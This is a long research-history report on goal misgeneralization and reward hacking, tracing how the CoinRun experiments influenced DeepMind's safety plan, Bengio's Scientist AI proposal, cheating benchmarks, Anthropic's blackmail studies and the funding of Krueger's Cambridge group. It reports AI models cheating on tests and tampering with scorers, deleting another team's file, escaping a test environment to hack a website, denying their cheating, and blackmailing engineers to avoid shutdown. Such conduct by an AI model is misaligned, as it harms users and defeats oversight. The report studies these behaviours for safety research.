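Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from AI systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They concentrate on misuse by people and on misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. ("Knowingly" is very broad here. It covers any cause that lies in the system or its training, even a bias that the model could not put into words.)

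They name goal misgeneralization and specification gaming as two possible sources of misalignment. In specification gaming, flaws in the reward function or training data create incentives that the designers don't want.

The plan adopts the vocabulary of goal misgeneralization and cites both 2022 papers, which report the experiments behind it. Its definition of specification gaming resembles the Cambridge work on reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues, but the plan does not cite that work there. It cites a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues and a collection of examples by Krakovna and colleagues.

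The influence also stayed within a small group. Rohin Shah, who led the plan, had proposed the term. Several of the other authors had worked on DeepMind's 2022 paper, and Vladimir Mikulik had written *2-D Robustness*. The plan shows that the idea moved from a few research papers into a laboratory's official approach, but it is weaker evidence that the experiments persuaded anyone who had not helped develop the idea.

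The distinction does affect what the plan recommends. To get better rewards, Shah and colleagues want AI systems to help human judges, for example by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers. But a system with a good reward may still behave badly outside its training situations, so they also want "robust training", which widens the range of those situations and searches for inputs that cause failures. These two recommendations match the two fixes for the grid with the coin, where the designer either corrects the reward function or varies the episodes. Their options include optimizing against worst-case outcomes, for which they cite Dennis and colleagues' work on regret.

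They aren't sure that robust training will be enough, because searching for failures might fix only the ones that are easiest to find. A system hiding its goal could misbehave only after seeing something its developers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but very hard to find. They tentatively suggest altering the network's internal activity so that it behaves as if it had seen the factors. But if the altered activity also represented "my developers want me to do this", training against the resulting behavior would teach the system the wrong lesson.

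Goal misgeneralization also weakens the argument that a system is safe because training rewarded it only for good behaviour. Shah and colleagues object that it is unclear how anyone could show that training covered enough of the situations the system will meet in use. This is probably the plan's most direct use of the CoinRun result, since that agent's training record was also perfect.

#### The least certain step toward deception

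The risk that most worries the DeepMind researchers is deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people don't want and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. They think this would take three things:

1. Specification gaming, so that training rewards some unwanted behaviour such as misleading the people who judge it. They consider this very common and hard to avoid.
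2. The ability to plan toward many different goals while in use. They consider this very likely as systems become more capable.
3. Goal misgeneralization that produces an unwanted long-term goal. They rate this anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on the model's inductive biases and the situations it meets.

If the other two conditions are as likely as they think, most of the uncertainty about deceptive alignment comes from goal misgeneralization. The existing experiments don't reduce that uncertainty much, because an agent that runs to the end of a level is very different from one that hides its intentions for months. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, researchers have examples of goal misgeneralization but have not seen it produce long-term goals.

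The plan's examples are also hard to sort into the two sources. In one, a company rewards an AI system that writes code based on how many of its changes go into use, and the system learns to get changes accepted instead of writing good code. Shah and colleagues blame the reward, which is also given for changes with subtle faults, but they use the same example to illustrate goal misgeneralization, because both goals fit the training. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, only the reward is at fault, because the system pursues exactly what the reward measures and so would keep earning high reward in new situations, unlike the CoinRun agent. The DeepMind researchers do warn that faulty training inputs and faulty learned goals may not be clearly separable.

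They describe the plan as a roadmap with many open problems. The plan is good evidence of how DeepMind's safety researchers think, but it doesn't show how the company trains its Gemini models.

### CoinRun in the case for a "Scientist AI"

Outside the companies, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same experiment to argue against building general-purpose agents at all. Most of the team worked at Mila, where Bengio had once taught Krueger, so the idea had again spread between researchers with existing ties.

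An obvious response to the danger of bad goals is to specify better ones. Bengio and colleagues think that this is very difficult, because a complete specification might have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. They then use CoinRun, which they call a "well-known toy example", to argue that even a perfect specification would not be enough, because the agent learned to go to the end of the level despite a correct reward. Since training and use always differ somewhat, they consider such failures "not unlikely". (Langosco and colleagues' test with the permeable wall suggests that the agent had really learned to move right, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

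The CoinRun experiment supports only this one step. To argue that a wrong goal could lead to catastrophe, Bengio and colleagues also claim that almost any goal gives a sufficiently intelligent agent reasons to preserve itself and gain power, and that small errors in a goal do more damage as the agent gets better at pursuing it. The experiment demonstrates neither claim, so someone could fully accept its results and still reject the conclusion.

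Their alternative, which they call Scientist AI, would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help researchers directly, or serve as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

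Suppose a Scientist AI had data on thousands of CoinRun levels in which a person approved of an agent reaching the coin at the right end. The data would fit equally well with the theory that the person wants the coin and the theory that the person wants the agent at the end. Training an agent on reward tends to leave it with one of these goals, but a Scientist AI is meant to keep both theories, perhaps with a probability of 50% each. If an agent then proposed running past a coin in the middle of a level, the guardrail would estimate a 50% chance that the person doesn't want this, and would block the move if its threshold were 1%.

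This is a sensible response to an ambiguous goal, but a neural network would have to approximate the probabilities and learn from limited data. It might give "the person wants the coin" far too low a probability, perhaps for the same reasons that the agent mostly ignored the coin. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training objective has a single best solution, which the network should approach as it gets more computing power. It is an open question whether the network would come close enough in unfamiliar situations, where a guardrail matters most.

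They also cite Skalse and colleagues, but only for the term "reward hacking", and they don't use the theorem. They explain the term by comparing reward hacking to the way companies exploit legal loopholes.

The two groups classify reward tampering differently. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a trained bear that grows strong enough to take the fish from its trainer's hand. They call it a kind of goal misgeneralization, because the system learned to value the reward signal instead of the goals people wanted it to learn. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. Both descriptions are reasonable, but only the second naturally suggests fixing the reward.

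### Cheating by current models

Many developers discovered reward hacking in their own work. According to NIST, the US standards agency, developers of the most advanced language models began to encounter it as they turned to reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development. A program that passes its tests usually works, but a model can also pass them by exploiting a gap in the tests or tampering with them. The developers now describe efforts to detect and prevent this during training. Since they met the problem themselves, these efforts are not evidence that Cambridge research on reward hacking influenced them.

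The security company Gray Swan measures how common such behaviour is in finished models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. As Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Gray Swan's own site gives the rates for the newest OpenAI and Google models below, and the others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

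| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The smallest differences probably mean little. If every scenario had one variant, a rate of 0.8% would be a single cheat in 125 runs. A rate of 1.1% implies that some scenarios have more variants, but the lowest scores still probably depend on a handful of runs. The difference between 1% and 60% is far too large to explain this way. Google's own models also differ widely. Its researchers wrote the 2025 plan, yet one of its models cheated in 8% of runs and another in almost two thirds, so knowing about specification gaming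 evidently doesn't prevent it.

In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This fits the 2022 definition well enough. The space freed is the proxy, and an agent that freed less but kept the file would have come closer to what people wanted. But one can't infer the cause from this. Training may have rewarded the model for finishing such tasks by any means, or it may have rewarded the right behaviour in other tasks and the model failed to extend it to this one. Someone would have to examine the training rewards to find out. Gray Swan's test measures only behaviour, so its rates can't distinguish a wrong reward from a wrong goal. A model might also have a low rate partly because it is good enough at the tasks to have little need to cheat.

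Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating only if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the scope of the task. It uses a language model to look for cheating in the record of each tested model's reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. If the rules forbid an action, an incomplete instruction can't explain it. But the instructions in a test are different from the rewards in training, so even these cases don't show whether goal misgeneralization or reward hacking produced the behaviour.

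Such cheating can also affect systems outside the test. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### When cheating spreads

Developers might tolerate occasional cheating on unimportant tasks if it stayed there. Several experiments suggest that it doesn't.

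Both the DeepMind plan and Bengio's group discuss an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models first trained on tasks where they could game the specification in minor ways, such as by telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward function. The DeepMind researchers describe this as a combination of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. The early training wrongly rewarded flattery, but nobody had rewarded the models for tampering with code.

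The forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a more direct test. The researchers finetuned models on examples of reward hacking that did little harm, then tested them on tasks where reward hacking would do serious harm. Successful reward hacking on these tasks rose from 28% to 78%. When they finetuned only on tasks without oversight, successful hacking that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. Both effects could be smaller in practice, because the tasks were artificial and had similar structures. The undesirable generalisation was greater in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, but one pair of models is little evidence about the effect of model size.

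This is a wrong training signal whose effects extend beyond the behavior it rewarded. It isn't goal misgeneralization in Langosco and colleagues' sense, because the training examples were themselves bad. The size of an error in the reward is a poor guide to the harm it causes, since rewarding trivial cheating can produce a model that cheats when a lot is at stake.

Cheating can even spread among agents without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected".

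Vaid then gave agents a new problem with no record of earlier work. Of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The first of these results looks like a wrong reward, because the instructions in effect made passing the visible tests the goal. But a wrong reward can't explain why the agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. The agents' weights didn't change during the experiment, so the cheats didn't spread through reward training. The spread is closer to the in-context learning that Anwar and colleagues discussed in their agenda. Catching a cheat may therefore do little good if other agents can still read it.

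### Why Claude's safety training did not carry over

Anthropic's own research offers a better chance to distinguish a wrong reward from a wrong goal, because the company knows how it trained its models. In an earlier case study, it had placed models from several developers in fictional ethical dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, asked why the Claude 4 models did this. They considered three explanations:

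1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless was accidentally encouraging such behaviour.
2. The behaviour was a bad generalization from other training, such as training for capabilities.
3. The safety training had gaps, and in situations it didn't cover, Claude fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about badly behaved AIs.

The researchers concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible for the misbehaviour. Almost all of that training had consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the dilemmas Claude acted as an agent that could use tools. Just adding descriptions of tools to the safety training substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tools were no help with the requests.

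This resembles moving the coin in CoinRun. A feature that never varied in training (the absence of tools) changed in the test, and varying it in training helped. Evan Hubinger, who advised the team that ran the original experiments, also co-wrote the Anthropic study. But developers have good reasons to diversify their training data whether or not they have heard of CoinRun, so the similarity is best treated as a laboratory finding the same problem in its own models.

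#### Teaching reasons instead of actions

Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways of closing the gap by giving Claude Sonnet 4 additional training. They averaged the results over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with examples of not misbehaving | 30 million | 15% |
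| Similar dilemmas, with examples that also discuss ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because the examples made only a small difference, even though every one of about 10,000 showed an assistant behaving well in a situation very similar to the tests. In CoinRun, by contrast, a few randomly placed coins had greatly reduced the failure. Evidently, more examples of the right behaviour don't always teach a language model the right lesson, even when they cover the right situations.

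The last row is the most encouraging, because its examples were quite unlike the tests. In these examples, a user asked for advice about a dilemma, and Claude gave a thoughtful answer in line with its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly lower than with no additional training.

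Good test results could also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on dilemmas similar to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Training on dilemmas similar to a test can therefore hide a problem without solving it. By contrast, the model trained on giving advice also did better on a separate, broader assessment.

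#### A wrong goal, but not quite the CoinRun kind

If Kutasov and colleagues are right, a wrong reward did not cause the blackmail. Their evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. They found that better safety data reduced the misbehaviour, but a remedy can work without addressing the original cause. Their stronger evidence is that the models' alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, even without the new data. If the rewards had been encouraging blackmail, alignment would probably have worsened.

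One result does point to a reward that would have been faulty if anyone had relied on it. The researchers tried selecting the examples with the preference model, the reward model that Anthropic used in training on human feedback, and this worked even worse than the 15% in the table. They think the preference model, like Claude, was poor at judging how to behave in these dilemmas. The same gap in the data could therefore have affected both the policy and the preference model that was supposed to correct it, which was also the problem with InstructGPT.

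The blackmail is closer to goal misgeneralization, since the models stayed competent but stopped behaving as intended. The match isn't perfect, because the CoinRun agent learned its proxy from the reward, whereas Claude apparently fell back on patterns from text it was trained on before its safety training. The misbehaviour was considerably more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Changing how the model predicted AIs would behave, by training it on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

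Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect of earlier training in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They took models that had learned to predict text but had no alignment training yet, and trained them on artificial documents discussing a model spec, a description of how a developer wants a model to behave. Two models could then receive identical alignment training and end up with different values, depending on which spec their documents had discussed.

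The alignment training in this experiment had nothing wrong with it, yet it didn't determine which values the models learned. This is the central claim of the 2022 goal misgeneralization papers, now demonstrated in language models. The result also agrees with Brown and Young's finding that a maze agent's first goal affects what it learns from the second. The researchers chose both specs, so neither model had learned a wrong goal. But a developer who searched the alignment data would not find the source of the difference between the models.

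## Where the researchers went and who paid for the work

Employers can pick up research ideas by hiring the people who worked on them, but this is hard to trace for Krueger's group because many of the people who wrote its papers never belonged to it. Of the nine people who wrote the two 2022 papers on goal misgeneralization and reward hacking, only Krueger, Lauro Langosco and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov were at Cambridge.

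### The money behind the Cambridge group

The Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on risks to humanity's long-term future, made the first grant in early 2021, before the group existed. It gave Krueger $200,000 for computing and salaries. Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers, explained the decision in its *May 2021* (2021) grant report.

Gleave thought the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley was the only university lab with a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety. Many doctoral students who cared about safety ended up in labs that studied something else. Gleave estimated that graduates of a safety lab would save six months to a year of reading and clarifying their thinking. The largest potential benefit of such a lab, though one of the less certain, was reaching researchers with no ties to effective altruism, the movement that had drawn many people into AI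 safety.

There were practical reasons too. The Cambridge lab that Krueger was joining had about two graphics processors per student. A Procgen agent took about 30 hours to train, so the ten training runs behind the CoinRun result would have occupied one student's share for more than six days. Krueger's job offer had come after many scholarship deadlines, so that year's applicants had few other sources of money.

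Gleave had some doubts about the grant. The fund did not restrict the money, so it could go to a student whom the managers would not have chosen. The lab would also matter less if many other safety researchers became professors. Gleave thought the grant was "(barely)" worth making for its short-term effects alone.

Most of the group's early money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1 million from Tallinn for the group's general support. In this process, recommenders estimate how much good additional money would do for each applicant, and the funders decide how far to rely on each recommender. The system favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, so a large grant doesn't mean that all six recommenders agreed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had arranged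 to share the cost with the Long-Term Future Fund, which would get back the first $120,000 of any money the group received through this process. If that $120,000 came out of the published $1 million, the group received $1.08 million from the two funds together.

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, added $250,000 over four years. In 2022 it also began paying the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers, to collaborate with Krueger. It initially gave $40,000, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — David Krueger Collaboration* (2022), and later raised the amount to $140,050.

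Two students, Langosco and Usman Anwar, had their own funding. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022) lists them among eleven doctoral students who would share about $1.84 million over five years. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, paid half of Anwar's award. Open Philanthropy separately gave Anwar £5,000 for research with Krueger.

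| Year | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $200,000, with up to $120,000 to be repaid | Computing and salaries |
| 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,000,000 | General support of the group |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $250,000 over four years | Krueger's machine learning research |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $40,000, later $140,050 | Collaboration with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
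| 2022 | Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute | Part of about $1,840,000 | Fellowships for Langosco and Anwar |

These grants are very unlikely to have paid for the first CoinRun and maze experiments, because Koch and colleagues published them a month before Krueger started at Cambridge. That project came out of AI Safety Camp. In the same round as Krueger's grant, the Long-Term Future Fund gave the camp $85,000 to let applicants test whether safety research suited them. The fund paid out that round in April 2021, when the team must have been close to finishing, so the money probably went mostly to later camps. The grants to Krueger's group could have helped pay for the extra tests in the 2022 version of the paper, since Langosco was Krueger's student by then.

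On the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *David Krueger* page, the same grantmaking team later credited its $200,000 grant with supporting publications that are "widely regarded as pioneering". Grantmakers have an interest in concluding that their grants worked, and it is hard to say which papers the group would have written without the money.

The funders were also not independent of one another, so their number is weaker evidence of the group's quality than it looks. Oliver Habryka helped to run the Long-Term Future Fund and was a recommender in the round that led to Tallinn's million. Tallinn also gave the fund $675,000 in that round. Evan Hubinger, who had advised the camp team, was a guest manager at the fund when it supported Krueger and the camp. In that round the fund also gave $60,000 to Adam Shimi, who commented on the CoinRun results, and $30,000 to Alexander Turner, who later supervised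 the study of the mouse network. Hubinger was mentoring Shimi and took no part in the vote on his grant. Gleave, who wrote the case for funding Krueger, later became a fellow in the same 2022 class as Langosco and Anwar.

The field was small, and the people who understood the work well enough to judge it mostly knew each other. They still funded researchers who disagreed with one another. The 2022 class also included Cassidy Laidlaw, whose definition of reward hacking competes with the one by Skalse and colleagues.

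Krueger later received support from CIFAR and Schmidt Sciences. He became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2025, under Canada's national AI strategy, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger* profile. Schmidt Sciences' *David Krueger* profile lists his Montreal work under its programme on the science of trustworthy AI.

### Members, visitors and co-authors

Langosco, Krasheninnikov and Anwar were all Krueger's doctoral students at Cambridge. Langosco had studied mathematics in Zurich and interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Krasheninnikov had worked at the same center, then spent a year on robotics and reinforcement learning at Sony AI. Because both had some experience of AI safety before they arrived, they are examples of the more direct benefit Gleave expected, which was to give students who already cared about safety somewhere to study it. Persuading others to care about safety might have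 mattered more.

Krasheninnikov's earlier work also connects the Cambridge group to DeepMind's. In 2019 he and Rohin Shah were joint first authors on a paper about inferring people's preferences from the state they have left the world in. In 2022 Krasheninnikov co-wrote the reward hacking paper, and Shah led DeepMind's paper on goal misgeneralization.

Since then Krasheninnikov has moved from the theory of reward functions to experiments on language models. One project, published in 2024 with Krueger and two outside researchers, used "password-locked" models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Because the experimenters know the ability is there, they can test whether a method for bringing out hidden abilities finds it. This addresses the 2024 agenda's problem of telling a missing ability from an unused one. A 2025 project used probes to detect high-stakes conversations.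 In January 2026 Krasheninnikov was still a Cambridge student, supervised by Richard Turner and by Krueger, who had left Cambridge in 2024.

Anwar was in the final year of the doctorate in April 2026 and was inviting suggestions about what to do afterwards.

Other people had looser ties to the group. Karim Abdel Sadek was an intern there while studying for a master's degree in Amsterdam, according to *Our Fellows*, a list from the research fellowship programme ERA. Abdel Sadek's ERA project was the work on regret-based training. ERA's *2024 Mentors* lists Fazl Barez, a research fellow at Oxford, as affiliated with the lab. Robert Kirk, who wrote the paper on reward model ensembles with Coste, Anwar and Krueger, was a doctoral student at University College London.

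Co-authoring a paper with Krueger isn't enough to make someone a member of his lab. Alan Chan and Nitarshan Rajkumar, for example, appear with Krueger, Langosco and Krasheninnikov on a paper listed by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), but that paper has 22 authors. The same caution applies to the 2022 papers, which were written mostly by people from AI Safety Camp, DeepMind, Oxford or Mila.

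Counting all of these people as products of the Cambridge group would greatly exaggerate its influence. Some of them influenced the group's work instead. Orseau brought the project a method from DeepMind for recognizing agents, and Krasheninnikov brought experience from Berkeley.

### Government jobs

Krueger worked for the British government from September to December 2023 as a research director at the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government had set it up earlier that year to study the risks of the most advanced models. Krueger also co-wrote its discussion paper on such models' capabilities and risks. During those months the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, so some biographies, such as the Center for AI Policy's *David Krueger*, name the Institute as Krueger's employer. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

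This is the most direct link between the group and a government, and Krueger was senior enough to influence what the Taskforce focused on. But the job lasted only about four months, and the discussion paper had other authors. Evidence that the government adopted something from the Cambridge research would have to come from a document or test that uses it, preferably one that cites it, rather than from Krueger's job title.

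Robert Kirk finished a doctorate in January 2025 on how finetuned language models and reinforcement learning agents generalize. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he is now a research scientist at the AI Security Institute and acting lead of its alignment red-teaming team. The team stress-tests models to find out what they tend to do, focusing on tendencies that could lead to a loss of human control. Before that, Kirk evaluated safeguards against misuse, particularly for models whose weights anyone can download.

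Kirk has studied why trained systems behave differently in new situations, and at the institute he now looks for situations in which models misbehave. The earlier ensemble experiments also tested how a system performs when something optimizes against its safeguards. However, Kirk learned much of this at University College London, and the institute may have hired him because it already wanted to answer such questions, in which case his move didn't cause its interest in the subject. His job therefore shows that his skills were useful to the institute, but not that it took an idea from Krueger's group.

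### From research to public campaigning

In 2025 Krueger founded Evitable, a nonprofit that tries to persuade the public to reject the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He took leave from the university for 2026 and stopped accepting new students, at least for now. The Long-Term Future Fund had hoped that his Cambridge lab would train safety researchers for years, but he led it there for little more than three.

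The change was not entirely sudden. In 2023 Krueger had initiated the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence in which many leading researchers and company heads called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Mila's profile of Krueger also lists outreach, governance and advocacy alongside technical research.

Krueger gave his reasons in *AI is not inevitable* (2025), the post that announced Evitable. He argues that there is a big risk, though not a certainty, that people will lose control of superhuman AI, and that nobody should take that risk if there is any tolerable alternative. He proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He sees the obstacles as political rather than technical, and thinks governments could enforce this because AI depends on concentrated supply chains, enormous investments and government support.

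Krueger compares his plan to the control of nuclear weapons. He admits that those weapons have slowly spread, but argues that superintelligence should be easier to prevent because it doesn't exist yet. One weakness of the comparison is that governments can restrict weapons-grade uranium without taking away much that ordinary people use, while a ban on advanced chips would affect products that many people and companies already rely on. Krueger writes that he doesn't know whether his plan is the best one, but that he hasn't heard a better one.

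Evitable gave a second reason in an appeal for donations. It argued that most current AI safety work probably won't be enough if alignment turns out to be hard, or if the catastrophe has another cause, such as AI that helps attackers more than defenders, or "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of what they do. Even a perfect solution to goal misgeneralization would not solve either of these last two problems. In a 2026 interview on the podcast For Humanity, Krueger likewise argued that research alone won't be enough, and that people have less than five years to change course.

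The announcement doesn't mention the findings that a correct reward can produce a wrong goal and that almost any proxy is hackable. Someone who helped show this might well conclude that alignment is hard, but the announcement's argument requires only a substantial chance of disaster and a workable alternative. The experiments are compatible with this choice and with that of other researchers who know them, including those at Google DeepMind, who still work on making advanced AI safe to build.

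Evitable planned to spend early 2026 producing explanations of AI risk, testing messages and placing them in the media. It would then build coalitions and try to make AI a prominent issue before the US midterm elections in November. It hoped the elections would be a "referendum" on whether companies should continue developing the most advanced AI.

Evitable acknowledged in its appeal that campaigning could polarize the public along party lines or damage the reputation of AI safety researchers unconnected to it. To reduce these risks, it promised careful fact-checking, political balance in its hiring and funding, and no hyperbolic rhetoric. At the time it had only $40,000 in tentative commitments from private donors, and Krueger was paying for the rest. It expected to raise more from donors including the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund,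 all of which had supported Krueger or one of his students at Cambridge. One supporter, JJ Hepburn, commented that the number of donors mattered more than the amount, because broad support would make the campaign more credible.

By 2026 Evitable, now based in Berkeley, described its mission more strongly, as helping communities "resist the trajectory of AI development". That September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported the proposal. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* that Krueger welcomed it but thought it didn't go far or fast enough. He wanted an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on developing frontier AI. The headline attributes to him the view that extinction is "just a matter of time" if the slowdown doesn't go far enough. In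 his announcement he had made a much weaker claim, based on uncertainty about whether people would lose control.
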